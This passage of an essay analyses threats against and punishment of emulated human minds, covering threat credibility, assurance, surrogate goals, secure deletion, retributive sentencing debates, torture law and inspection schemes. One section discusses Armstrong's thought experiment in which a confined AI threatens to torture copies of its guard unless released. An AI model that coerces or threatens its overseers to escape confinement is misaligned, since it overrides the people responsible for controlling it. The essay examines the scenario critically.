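Pfundstein Chamberlain's worry about people who don't mean their threats applies here in a different form, because anyone can falsely claim to hold a stolen brain scan. Suppose only one such message in a thousand is true, and a real thief would punish 90 percent of refusals and 10 percent of compliance. Then q − a is 0.0008, and a threat of ten years of isolation would justify less than three days of labor. A liar could respond by threatening a thousand years, or a million, with no extra effort. A target who did not become more skeptical as the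 claims grew would end up working for whoever threatened the longest punishment.

A thief who really had the copy could prove it by having the copy answer a private question, as long as nobody could find the answer in the person's messages or diary.

### Fear of punishment after giving in

Drones may be worse at assuring people that they will be spared if they comply. The Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) summarizes an article in which Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto conclude that armed drones are poor tools for coercing terrorists. They think constant surveillance and low-risk strikes expose terrorists to more danger but make it hard to promise restraint convincingly. Someone who gives up fighting can still be watched and killed at little risk to the attacker.

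Theorists of coercion have often taken assurance, the promise to spare a target that complies, for granted, because punishing takes resources that a coercer has no reason to spend after getting what it wanted. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, rejects this reasoning even for ordinary wars and sanctions, and it no longer applies when punishing takes almost no resources. He describes an "assurance dilemma" in which the steps that make a threat more believable make the assurance less so. A stronger state can more easily carry out its threat, but it can also more easily hurt a target that has already complied. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, likewise traces the credibility of assurances to power and a reputation for restraint. Pauly reports that in their survey experiments, a record of breaking bargains made later assurances less convincing.

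Pauly's evidence comes from pressure on four countries to give up nuclear weapons programs. In Iraq, Saddam came to believe that sanctions would continue whether or not he admitted inspectors, so he saw little point in admitting them. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 made threats against Qaddafi in Libya more frightening, but he responded by asking for assurances. American and British officials shared intelligence with him to show that they would learn nothing new from a confession, and he gave up his program that year. Eight years later, American and British air power helped overthrow him.

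Iran fits Pauly's theory less well, because it scaled back its weapons work in 2003 under the threat of invasion, although nobody had tried to assure it. Pauly argues that targets will risk more on the other side's restraint when the threatened punishment is severe. This is consistent with the compliance model, in which a large H can make up for a small gap between q and a. His explanation makes the theory harder to test, since a severe threat can succeed with very little assurance. He counts concessions in 15 of 21 attempts to stop nuclear programs, but the count includes partial and temporary ones, and he does not offer the success rate as evidence for the theory.

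Two of the reasons he gives for punishment after compliance apply readily to emulations. One is that several parties may be able to punish the same target. If ten gangs hold copies of one person, paying the first gang may save the copy it holds, but it doesn't restrain the other nine, and the person can expect nine more demands.

The other reason is that a person who concedes, for example by working for a month to protect a copy, shows the operator that they care about it and will give in to a threat. The operator can then ask for more and has a reason to keep the copy.

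### Punishment that nobody can check

An operator can punish an emulation in secret or fake the punishment, whereas other states can usually see whether a bombing took place. A target who sees a video of a copy begging for mercy may be watching a real emulation, an imitation with no feelings, or an old recording.

An operator gains a reputation only from what others can observe. If fake screams frighten workers as much as real ones, an operator who wants only obedience will fake them, because even a punishment that needs little computing power needs more than replaying a recording. An operator also gains no reputation for restraint if nobody can tell whether it is secretly hurting a copy of somebody who complied. Only people who want the suffering itself still have a reason to punish in secret, and they have that reason whether or not the target complies. The harder it is to check on a punishment,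 the closer q and a should therefore be, which weakens the threat.

An operator can overcome doubt about whether a punishment happened by releasing the victim. Friends could question someone who had spent a year in isolation, and a year of convincing memories would be hard to invent if, as Hanson assumes, people can make only limited tweaks to emulated minds. Another method uses what Hanson calls a safe. Two emulations each put a temporary copy of themselves into a sealed computer, where the copies can share secrets, and the computer then returns a single yes or no. The target's copy could inspect the evidence inside the safe and report whether the punishment was real, but the target would have to trust whoever ran the safe.

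Restraint is much harder to prove. The operator could publish the program that runs a hostage copy, so the target could confirm that the program stops when the target complies. But this would not show whether duplicates were running on other machines.

Schelling thought a long record of keeping one's word might supply the missing assurance, but an emulation may be unable to rely on such a record. After the emulation had worked for a month, the operator could restore it to the moment before the demand and repeat the threat. The emulation would think it was the first time, even if it had already complied fifty times. The operator could also forge any history it showed the emulation. Hanson expects emulations to want reliable records of when they were copied, but those records would help here only if someone other than the operator kept them and the emulation had a trustworthy way to read them.

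### When the victim is a copy

If the operator threatens a copy of the target, H depends on how much the target cares about copies. Let w be the weight that the target gives to a copy's suffering compared with its own. With q at 90 percent and a at 10 percent, a month of labor is worth doing to save one copy from ten years of isolation if

1 < 0.8 × 120 × w

This holds if w is above about 1 percent. If the target adds up suffering across a thousand copies, they need to care only a thousandth as much about each one as they would about a single copy. Almost anyone who cares about copies at all would therefore meet a small demand, but someone who doesn't care about them would refuse any demand.

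We do not know how people would feel about their copies. Hanson expects ems to see the end of a short-lived copy as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as a death. This attitude might not extend to torture. He also expects mind theft to provoke great moral outrage. A living person might regard a copy as a stranger, but many people would give up something to save even a stranger from torture.

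Whether the threat comes before or after the copying could also matter. Someone who learns that an operator copied them last year can say that whatever was done to the copy happened to someone else. An emulation that hears the threat before the operator copies it has more to fear, because the punished copy will remember refusing.

Speed also lets the operator press for a quick answer. Schelling notes that threats meant to make someone act often require the threatener to start the punishment and continue until the other side gives in. At a speed factor of 1,000,000, a person who spends one minute thinking leaves the copy in pain for nearly two subjective years. But the ten-year sentence takes only about five minutes, and once it ends, complying can no longer shorten it. So the operator has to allow enough time for an answer, or threaten to begin again.

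### A target who might be the copy

A target who does not care about copies of himself is still exposed to the threat if he might be one of them. In a thought experiment that Stuart Armstrong published in 2010, an AI confined to a computer asks its human guard to let it out and threatens to make many copies of him and torture them if he refuses. It says the copies will have the same experience he is having now, so he cannot be sure he is the one outside the computer.

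If there are N copies and one original, and the guard thinks he is equally likely to be any of them, the chance that he is a copy is

N ÷ (N + 1)

One copy makes this chance 50 percent, and nine make it 90 percent. Further copies add little, so an operator would not need millions. The lowest estimate at 2026 prices is $2 for a subjective hour. At that rate, re-creating five minutes of the guard's experience would cost about 17 cents per copy, but torturing each copy for a thousand years after a refusal would cost $17.5 million. That is a good reason to doubt the threat unless computing becomes far cheaper.

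A living guard whose brain nobody has scanned can dismiss the threat, because the AI has nothing to copy. An emulation cannot dismiss it so easily, but should still consider what the operator would gain by torturing copies that cannot open the door. The operator needs the original to open it, and once the original has refused, torture would serve only to keep the operator's word or satisfy its spite.

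Giving in may not help much either. A copy that agrees to open the door is of no further use to the operator, who may delete it or hurt it anyway. If the guard is the original, he has released an AI that was willing to torture him.

In Hanson's em society, this threat might backfire. An em who received such a bizarre ultimatum might take it for a simulated loyalty test, refuse the blackmailer and report the conversation.

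### Refusing every threat

A target could adopt a policy of refusing all threats, even when giving in to a particular one would harm it less. An operator who knows about the policy and believes the target will follow it gains nothing by threatening the target.

How firm the policy has to be depends on the infliction cost. Let G be what the operator gains if the target complies, k the cost of carrying out the punishment, and x the chance that the target gives in. An operator who always punishes refusal and always spares compliance profits from making the threat if x × G is greater than (1 − x) × k, which is the same as

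x > k ÷ (G + k)

Suppose the month of labor is worth $5,000 and the operator carries out the threat if the target refuses. If ten years of isolation cost $175,000, the operator needs a 97 percent chance of compliance to profit on average. If they cost $50, a 1 percent chance is enough, so even a target who refuses 98 times out of 100 is worth threatening. A policy of refusing therefore works best when punishment is expensive. An operator who is bluffing loses nothing by making the threat, but the target can refuse without being harmed.

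Emulations might find it easier than humans to prove that they would refuse to comply with a threat. An operator could threaten a hundred test copies, see every one refuse, and give up. But the operator might use the tests to find out what wording or moment of exhaustion would make one give in. The copies would also have to live through the threats, and perhaps through enough of the punishment to show that they could bear it.

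The policy also needs a definition of a threat. A court that promises prison for theft is making a threat in Schelling's sense, so an emulation that defied every conditional penalty would have to defy the law. If the emulation exempts penalties it considers legitimate, operators will present their demands as rules.

A policy of refusing to give in to threats doesn't protect a target from an operator who punishes it to frighten others, because that operator can benefit even if the target never gives in. It also doesn't protect a target from an operator who sets up an automatic punishment before learning about the policy, because the punishment happens anyway.

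### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is something harmless that a target starts to care about so that people will threaten it instead of what the target already cared about. For example, an emulation might come to dread seeing a certain blue circle as much as it dreads ten years of isolation. An operator who wanted a month of labor could then threaten to display the circle. If the threat failed and the operator carried it out, the emulation would see the circle instead of spending ten years alone.

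A surrogate goal works only if the operator believes that the target will give in to the new threat as readily as to the old one, so the target has to give in as often as before. The surrogate goal therefore protects the target from the punishment but not from the loss of labor. It may even increase that loss, because people who would never isolate anyone for ten years might be willing to draw a circle.

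The target's dread must also motivate it without itself being a torment. If seeing the circle caused as much distress as ten years alone, the surrogate would achieve nothing. Software designed from the start to make decisions might be able to separate motivation from suffering. An emulated human would probably find this very difficult, since people cannot choose what they fear. Hanson's limited set of tweaks might not include the necessary change. An operator could also test a few copies and find that they still feared isolation more than the circle.

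If isolation costs $175,000 and drawing a circle costs nothing, an operator who expects some refusals would rather threaten to draw the circle. If isolation also becomes nearly free, the operator no longer has a financial reason to cooperate by switching threats and may make both. If torturing an emulation were a crime, the operator would have another reason to prefer the circle.

### A secure way to end the run

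Hanson expects ems usually to have a right to suicide. If an emulation can reliably end its own run, no punishment can be much worse for it than deletion. Let D be how bad deletion would be for the target. If D is smaller than H, the target should comply only if

C < (q − a) × D

A target who thinks deletion is as bad as five years of isolation would agree to at most 48 months of labor for the operator who usually keeps its word, down from 96. If the target would rather endure the ten years of isolation than be deleted, the option of deletion doesn't change how much labor it would agree to.

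A backup makes the option of ending the run much more powerful. If a trustworthy company holds an archive copy from five minutes earlier, a target that ends its run loses five minutes of memories and can continue from the archive. If the target regards the restored copy as itself, D is then close to zero, and an operator could extract almost no labor by threatening the running mind. But the archive is another copy that somebody might steal.

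The main difficulty is securing the deletion option, because the operator's hardware would have to carry out the deletion, and the operator could ignore the command or save the mind's state first. A safer arrangement would encrypt the emulation so that it could run only with a key held by an independent trustee, who would withdraw the key on request. A thief with an unencrypted copy could still run it without a deletion option. A living person whose copy is the hostage may have no way to delete it.

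An emulation's option to end its run also has to work at the emulation's own speed. A human trustee would take far too long to approve a request from a mind running a million times faster. An automatic system could respond faster, but a mind in temporary despair might then end its run before it could reconsider. A waiting period measured in subjective time would reduce that danger, but a mind being tortured would suffer somewhat longer. An operator could also use the option to get rid of unwanted minds by making their lives miserable until they asked to stop.

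Deletion is the only one of these replies that could help against someone who wants the suffering for its own sake. Schelling observes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that coercion leaves no room for a bargain if the victim's pain is the punisher's "greatest delight." For such an operator, q and a are both close to 1, so whether the victim gives in makes little difference. A surrogate goal fails too, because this operator wants real pain, not a blue circle. Secure deletion would limit the harm, but an operator who enjoys torture will look for copies without this protection.

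An operator with mixed motives might spare a target whose work is worth more to the operator than the pleasure of hurting it. The target should then deliver the work in installments, so that the operator would lose the remaining work by starting the punishment. This gives the target some assurance without requiring it to trust the operator, but only while it has work left that the operator wants.

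## Just punishment, torture and legal protection

Unlike a blackmailer, a court that tortured an emulation would need to justify its suffering. The usual justification for very severe sentences is retribution, the idea that offenders should suffer in proportion to their crimes. In a post about the Pelka murder, Roache asked how far that idea goes once technology removes the practical limits on punishment.

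### The argument from the Pelka case

Roache thought thirty years in prison was "almost laughably inadequate" for Daniel Pelka's killers. The law guaranteed them clean cells, food, medical treatment and a way to complain about cruel staff, none of which they had given Daniel. She rejected the death penalty and looked for ways to make prison itself more severe. In the uploading version, a criminal would serve a thousand-year sentence, followed by several subjective centuries of rehabilitation, all by sunset. Readers pointed out that thirty years was only the minimum before parole, and that English judges can sentence a murderer to life without parole.

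Roache, in *More cyborg justice*, an interview from 2014, explained the reasoning behind the post. It has four steps:

1. A punishment should be proportional to the crime.
2. Nobody offered the choice would take Daniel's fate over his murderers' thirty years, so their punishment was less than proportional.
3. British law bans harsher penalties, such as execution and physical pain, as inhumane.
4. If technology could make punishment more severe without making it inhumane, someone who cared only about retribution would have to endorse it.

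Roache offered the last step as an "initial sense" and added that she was not a pure retributivist. In *The future of punishment*, her clarification from the same year, she called the idea an exercise in philosophy, not a proposal for reform. Ari Schulman, unconvinced, complained in The New Atlantis that her original post had raised no ethical objections to its own proposals. That is nearly true, since the post's only concession, at the end, was that what counts as humane is debatable. Roache later admitted that the post was more emotional than her usual writing. But the argument is worth examining whether or not she believes it.

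### Whether severity can increase without cruelty

David Wallace pointed out in a comment on the post that whips, racks and branding irons could already make a sentence as severe as anyone could want. Britain does not use them because most people think it wrong for the state to inflict that much suffering, even on people who have inflicted it themselves. Wallace concluded that society has already given up on matching the suffering of the crime, so it does not need new technology to do so. Roache replied that there might be a "humanity gap", meaning room to make the most severe sentences more unpleasant before they became torture.

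Another commenter, Owen Schaefer, doubted that a long simulated sentence would fit into this gap. Most prisoners prefer life in prison to death, so extra years of ordinary prison life might benefit them. An operator could make the extra years so unpleasant that living them would be worse than not living them, but deliberately causing that much distress looks like psychological torture.

Schaefer's dilemma is stronger for a fast emulation than for a living prisoner. A tolerable year in prison punishes a living person because it replaces a year of freedom. An emulation that serves a thousand years in a day still has the same future in the outside world, so tolerable years punish it much less. The dilemma is weaker if minds wear out with experience, as Hanson expects, because the sentence would then use up years that the prisoner could have spent free.

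Roache's second step also creates a problem for her proposal. She suggests that one reason courts impose very long sentences is to translate a short period of intense suffering into a long period of milder suffering, and that this translation fails in Daniel's case. If it fails because no amount of mild suffering is as bad as what happened to him, a thousand years in prison would not be proportional either. If a long enough sentence could match it, the court would still have to show that the right length is a thousand years and not sixty.

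Luke Davies called the proposed technologies torture and argued on Practical Ethics that the law should prohibit them, although he admitted that he had no principle for distinguishing torture from severe but fair punishment. In the comments, Sandberg asked whether "grossly inhumane" expresses anything beyond current cultural standards. Roache similarly asked, in a 2014 interview excerpted on Gizmodo, whether people consider prison humane only because they grew up with it. Her question is a good reason to reconsider locking someone up for most of their life, but it doesn't make a thousand-year sentence more humane.

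### Whether the prisoner is the offender

Roache doubted that anyone could establish whether uploading transfers a person to a computer, kills them or copies them. The answer determines whom a court would punish. If the scan leaves the brain intact, the murderer remains in the cell, and somebody else who remembers the murder begins a thousand years of labor. If the scan destroys the brain and the upload is a different person, the court has executed the offender and punished an innocent person. For a thousand-year sentence, even a one-in-ten chance that the upload is someone else would mean an expected hundred years of undeserved punishment.

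If the copy deserves punishment because it has the murderer's memories, character and intentions, then every copy made after the crime deserves it too, and a court that ran a hundred of them for 1,000 years each would impose 100,000 years for one murder. A copy restored from a backup made before the murder never decided to kill anyone, although it might well have done so in the same circumstances.

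These doubts matter much less when the offender was already an emulation at the time of the crime. The operator can punish it by changing the surroundings and speed of the running program, without a scan, so the prisoner is as clearly the offender as an ordinary convict is.

### Whether any crime deserves a thousand years

Roache thought the new technology would raise no special ethical problem for consequentialists, who judge a punishment by its effects and would only need data on which methods work. There is little evidence that extreme sentences deter crime, and a consequentialist has to count the prisoner's suffering against the punishment. In *Altering Prisoners' Sense of Time*, a law school blog article about drugs that would make a sentence feel longer, Thiriot (2017) concludes that such drugs could serve only retribution and would not aid rehabilitation.

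By contrast, the expressivists Ryu and Sewell (2025) argue in *Punishing to Send a Message* that punishment is justified by expressing a fitting message. Expressing that message does not require a thousand-year sentence, because what a sentence expresses depends partly on how it compares with other sentences. Where thirty years is among the harshest penalties in use, it already expresses very strong condemnation. If courts began imposing thousand-year sentences, thirty years would come to seem lenient.

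The remaining justification is retribution. Most retributivists hold that more serious crimes should be punished more severely, but this principle only sets the order of sentences, not their length. A scale from one year for theft to 30 years for murder satisfies it, and so does a scale from 33 years for theft to 1,000 for murder. To choose between them, a retributivist has to say how much punishment a particular crime deserves.

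One way to justify a 1,000-year sentence is to match it to the harm the victim suffered. Suppose a murdered child would have lived another 80 years, and that a year in prison is as bad as losing a year of life, though most prisoners would disagree. The death would then justify 80 years. If the child was also abused for six months, each day of abuse would have to be as bad as five years in prison to justify the other 920. Some people may believe that about the worst abuse, but a judge could hardly reach that figure without choosing the sentence first.

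The same arithmetic would allow a thousand-year sentence for somebody who murdered a thousand people, since that is only one year per victim. A common objection to eternal hell, that no finite crime can deserve infinite punishment, doesn't rule out this sentence because a thousand years is finite. Anyone who thinks that even a mass murderer should not suffer for that long needs a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the crime.

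Some retributivists accept such a limit. In *State, Be Not Proud*, Markel (2005) argues that retributive justice depends on "modesty and dignity in modes of punishment", and opposes the death penalty on retributive grounds. Such a retributivist can accept that Daniel's killers suffered less than he did and still refuse to make them suffer more. The fourth step of Roache's argument therefore applies only to people who think proportionality should decide how severe a punishment is, up to the point where it becomes inhumane.

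A very long sentence could also outlast its justification. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a convict may deserve less punishment if he has only weak psychological connections to himself at the time of the crime. After nine hundred years, a prisoner might remember nothing of the murder and share none of the murderer's beliefs or desires.

Even if an emulation deserved to suffer, its operator would not necessarily have the right to punish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* notes that legal punishment raises distinctive questions about the state and its relationship to its citizens. A company that rents out servers does not have that relationship with the minds running on them.

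### Measuring a sentence by the clock or by experience

The law professor Adam Kolber has argued that courts pay too much attention to the length of a sentence and too little to how the offender experiences it. In *The Subjective Experience of Punishment* (2009), he imagines two offenders, Sensitive and Insensitive, who commit the same crime and serve four years in identical prisons. Sensitive lives in constant fear, while Insensitive finds prison merely unpleasant. Kolber thinks Sensitive has received the harsher punishment, and that a theory of punishment that ignores this can't justify the distress the state knowingly causes.

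Kolber illustrates the point with a Sadistic Warden who makes prisoners more anxious by putting a chemical in their water supply. He argues that we would have no moral grounds to object if prisoners' experiences had no bearing on how severe their punishment is. He thinks retributivists must either adjust sentences to what each offender is likely to experience or give up some proportionality, and with it part of their claimed advantage over consequentialists. He doesn't propose shorter sentences for sensitive people, however, since there may be practical reasons to give everyone the same term.

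In reply, *Retributivists Need Not and Should Not Endorse the Subjectivist Account of Punishment* (Simons, 2009) describes a machine that gives an offender, in five minutes, the illusion of having spent ten years in prison without seeing family or friends. Simons expects most people to agree that this would not be adequate punishment, because the offender has not really lost any liberty or opportunities. The ratio of ten years to five minutes is about 1,050,000, almost the same as the speed factor in Roache's example.

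But an emulation that runs for ten subjective years in a locked virtual room has actually been unable to leave for ten years of its life. Simons's description of an illusory sentence would better fit a machine that planted false memories of prison. The emulation does lose much less in the outside world, where its children are only five minutes older. Simons shows that losses in the outside world are part of the punishment, so a purely subjective measure is incomplete. This does not show that the experience itself matters little.

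His other objections mostly concern differences between people. He argues that the state is not responsible for every prisoner's sensitivities, and that it would be absurd to punish an insensitive robber as severely as a typical murderer just to make him suffer as much as other robbers. Markel and Flanders (2010), in *Bentham on Stilts*, similarly accept that people react differently to the same punishment but deny that this is critically relevant to how a liberal democracy designs and justifies retributive punishment. Gray (2010), in *Punishment as Suffering*, also argues against Kolber's position.

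All of them could still object to a sentence measured by the clock. The operator chooses an emulation's speed, and anyone with access to the machine's records can read it, so speed differs from a prisoner's personal sensitivity. It is closer to height in "truncation", another punishment Kolber imagined, in which a blade sweeps past exactly six feet above the ground, leaving short people unharmed and decapitating very tall people. A five-year sentence measured by the clock would be just as unequal, because it would last five subjective years for an emulation running at human speed and 5,000 for one running a thousand times faster.

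The better rule is to set the maximum sentence in subjective time and also record the clock time, since the prisoner's losses outside depend on clock time. Until a legislature adopted such a rule, courts could apply the principle of reading ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's sentenced upload would then serve four subjective years rather than four clock years.

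Subjective time alone can't measure severity either. Kolber's *Unintentional Punishment* compares five years at San Antonio prison with five years at the Ohio State Penitentiary, where prisoners spend 23 hours a day in small cells with the lights on, and notes that the second is surely more severe. A court sentencing an emulation would have to specify its surroundings and company too, because the operator could make them far worse than those of any existing prison.

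Roache calls it horrifying that the present system can lock up very young people and never release them, and thinks a humane punishment that took little time would be better. At a speed factor of 1,000, a parent could serve five subjective years in 44 hours, and their children would hardly notice the absence. But a reply to Roache in Eastwest doubts that a forty-year sentence served in a single night would satisfy victims or protect society, and Thiriot also thinks victims would find it hard to see the offender free so soon. If voters judged sentences by how much real time they took, politicians might lengthen forty subjective years to four thousand.

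### What the law says about living prisoners

The 1984 United Nations Convention against Torture defines torture as severe physical or mental pain or suffering, intentionally inflicted for a purpose such as punishment, intimidation or getting a confession. A public official must inflict it, instigate it, or consent or acquiesce to it. A simulated hell run by a court would clearly fit this definition if its prisoners counted as persons. Article 2 allows no exceptions, even for war or other public emergencies, so a government could not legally defend the hell by showing that it deterred murder. More than 170 states have joined the Convention, and as Thiriot notes, the ban is also *jus cogens*, a norm of international law that no treaty can set aside.

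A government might instead rely on the last sentence of the definition, which excludes suffering that arises only from lawful sanctions. In 1997, Nigel Rodley, then the UN's special rapporteur on torture, argued that this exclusion covers only practices that the international community widely accepts as legitimate, such as imprisonment. He rejected the view that a national statute is enough to make a punishment lawful, which would let any state legalize torture by passing a law. On Rodley's reading, a government could use the exclusion to defend an ordinary virtual prison but not a simulated hell.

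The Nelson Mandela Rules, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2015, set a more specific limit on solitary confinement. They define it as at least 22 hours a day without meaningful human contact, and prohibit it for more than 15 days in a row. The rules are not binding, and they were written for prisoners whose days are the same length as everyone else's. At a speed factor of 52,560, an emulation would reach 15 subjective days in 25 seconds. If the operator counted the 15 days by the clock instead, an emulation could spend 41 subjective years alone within the limit, even at a factor of 1,000.

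In *Vinter and Others v United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a life sentence is inhuman or degrading unless the prisoner has some prospect of release and a way to have the sentence reviewed. The court found clear support in international practice for a first review within 25 years. In 2017 it accepted the British system because ministers could release a prisoner on exceptional grounds. The reasoning in *Vinter* also seems to apply to a sentence of a thousand subjective years, even if it is not technically a life sentence for an emulated mind that can complete it in less than a day. A prisoner may change so much that the original grounds for detention no longer hold, and nobody would find out without a review.

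The United States is more permissive. Thiriot cites the law professor Richard Frase's finding that the Supreme Court had sided with the prisoner in only one of six challenges to the length of a prison term since 1980. American courts can already impose thousand-year sentences, but so far these have ended when the prisoner died. Uploading a prisoner would make some existing sentences much more severe than the judge intended, as Sandberg pointed out about longer lifespans in a comment on Roache's post.

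### Whether the law would protect an emulation

The Convention against Torture protects any "person" but doesn't define the word, and no court has had to decide whether it includes an emulated human. Even if it did, the Convention wouldn't cover a thief who secretly tortured a stolen copy, because its definition of torture requires an official's involvement or acquiescence. Officials who knew about such crimes and did nothing might meet that requirement. Otherwise the emulation would depend on ordinary laws against assault and false imprisonment, whose drafters had living bodies in mind.

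As of 2026, at least three American states had moved in the opposite direction, with statutes that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence: Idaho since 2022, North Dakota since 2023 and Utah since 2024. None of the statutes was written with brain emulations in mind. An emulation's lawyer could argue that a copied human mind is a human intelligence on artificial hardware, and so not an artificial intelligence. The state could answer that the emulation is software running on a machine, and that all three statutes also deny personhood to inanimate objects. The lawyer's argument would be harder to win under a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, which defines artificial intelligence to include any system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions and would declare all such systems nonsentient.

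A legislature could protect emulations without recognizing them as persons. The same three statutes deny personhood to animals, yet all three states punish animal cruelty. A law against torturing emulations could work the same way, and would probably be easier to pass than one giving them the right to vote or own property. But emulations would still have no right to sue or to refuse to be run, so they would depend on prosecutors to act for them.

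Living people who receive threats about their copies already have some protection. In England, blackmail is an unwarranted demand with menaces, made for gain in money or other property, and the menace can be anything sufficiently unpleasant to the person who hears it. A gang that demanded money to stop torturing a copy would commit this crime even if the copy was not a person or did not exist.

### How fast an inspector would have to be

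A ban on torturing emulations would be hard to enforce because time passes much faster for the victim than for the inspector. The table shows how long a prisoner would wait for help at three speed factors.

| What the prisoner waits for | Clock time | At factor 1,000 | At 52,560 | At 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An inspector answers the call | 30 seconds | 8 hours | 18 days | 11 months |
| The inspector reaches the building | 2 hours | 12 weeks | 12 years | 228 years |
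| A judge issues a warrant | 1 day | 2.7 years | 144 years | 2,700 years |

At the middle speed, where a subjective year takes ten minutes, the prisoner would pass the Mandela Rules' 15-day limit on solitary confinement in about 25 seconds, before anyone could call for help. The Convention has an optional protocol under which independent inspectors make unannounced visits to prisons, but they can only see what is running at the time. Between two monthly visits, an operator using a higher speed could run a thousand-year sentence in nine hours and delete the prisoner.

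Courts could solve part of the problem by having the program pause automatically whenever a prisoner requests help. A judge could then take a week to decide while no time passed for the prisoner, who could appeal as often as an ordinary convict. But the pause would have to be outside the operator's control. A prisoner could also postpone even a justified sentence indefinitely by making a request every few seconds.

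### Speed limits, inspection and secure hardware

A speed limit would give inspectors time to act. If they need a clock time t to respond and emulations may run at a speed factor of at most s, a victim who can raise the alarm suffers for no more than

s × t

before help arrives. To keep this within 15 subjective days when inspectors take one clock day, the limit would have to be 15 times human speed. If they could respond in ten minutes, it could be 2,160.

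A speed limit would not reduce the total suffering an operator could cause with a given set of processors, because the operator could run more minds at a lower speed. It would also be very costly in an economy of fast workers like the one Hanson predicts. A more practical law might limit the speed only of minds that have no independent trustee with the power to pause or move them. This would leave most workers free to run fast and be compatible with Sandberg's proposed right to live in real time.

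With 2026 hardware, inspectors could find fast runs more easily than slow ones. Even on the lowest estimate of the computing power needed to emulate a brain, running a subjective year in ten minutes would take about 52,560 H100s. The chips alone would use as much electricity as 30,000 American homes. A single mind at human speed needs far less hardware, and on the same estimate a criminal might run one for years without attracting attention. Monthly visits could catch such a run in progress, but only if inspectors knew where to look. If hardware became a thousand times more efficient, fast runs would also become much easier to hide.

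In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a set of tentative claims first circulated in 2022, Shulman and Bostrom call the mistreatment of minds inside computers "mindcrime" and treat preventing it as a problem for society as a whole. Preventing it completely would require monitoring what every sufficiently powerful computer runs, which would be intrusive even if it protected emulations. A law could begin with data centers, which already meter their customers' use and could report programs that look like brain models. The reports would have to come from the hardware, since a customer could encrypt or disguise the program.

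In *Digital suffering: why it's a problem and how to prevent it* (2022), the philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley propose monitoring digital minds from the inside, a strategy called Access, Monitor, Prevent. Developers would create only digital minds whose experiences they could infer from how the system functions, then watch for functional states that indicate suffering and keep the system from entering them. Saad and Bradley think the strategy suits brain emulation especially well, because a faithful emulation functions like a human brain and we know a good deal about which brain states go with pain in humans.

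They justify inferring experience from function with the philosopher David Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument. In this thought experiment, a switch replaces part of somebody's brain with a silicon circuit that does exactly the same job. If the two gave rise to different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth would repeatedly change the person's experience without them noticing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experiences must be the same. Skeptics can give the same reply to this as to Karnofsky's argument about replacing neurons.

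The main advantage of such a monitor for a fast emulation is speed. It would run on the same hardware as the mind and could pause the program within a subjective second, long before a human inspector learned of the abuse. But it would have to distinguish torture from ordinary suffering. An emulation grieving for a friend or training for a virtual marathon would not want to be paused. The monitor could ask the emulation whether it wanted to continue, as long as the operator could not read or forge the answer. A torturer could also use an accurate monitor's readings to find out what hurts most.

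A monitor offers no protection if the operator can remove it. Secure hardware could run an emulation only while the monitor was working, and could keep a record of the mind's speed and surroundings that the operator could not alter. This would restrain companies that bought their machines legally, but a thief with an unencrypted copy could still run it on a machine without these restrictions, so the law would also need to control the copies.

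That conflicts with another of Shulman and Bostrom's proposals. They suggest that when developers shut down an AI system that might matter morally, they should store its full state so that somebody could restart it later and perhaps compensate it. For an emulation, this could make shutdown temporary instead of fatal. But every stored mind could also become a victim for as long as the archive lasted. An archive could lower this risk by encrypting each mind and dividing the key between trustees in different countries, so that neither a thief nor a single government could start it alone.
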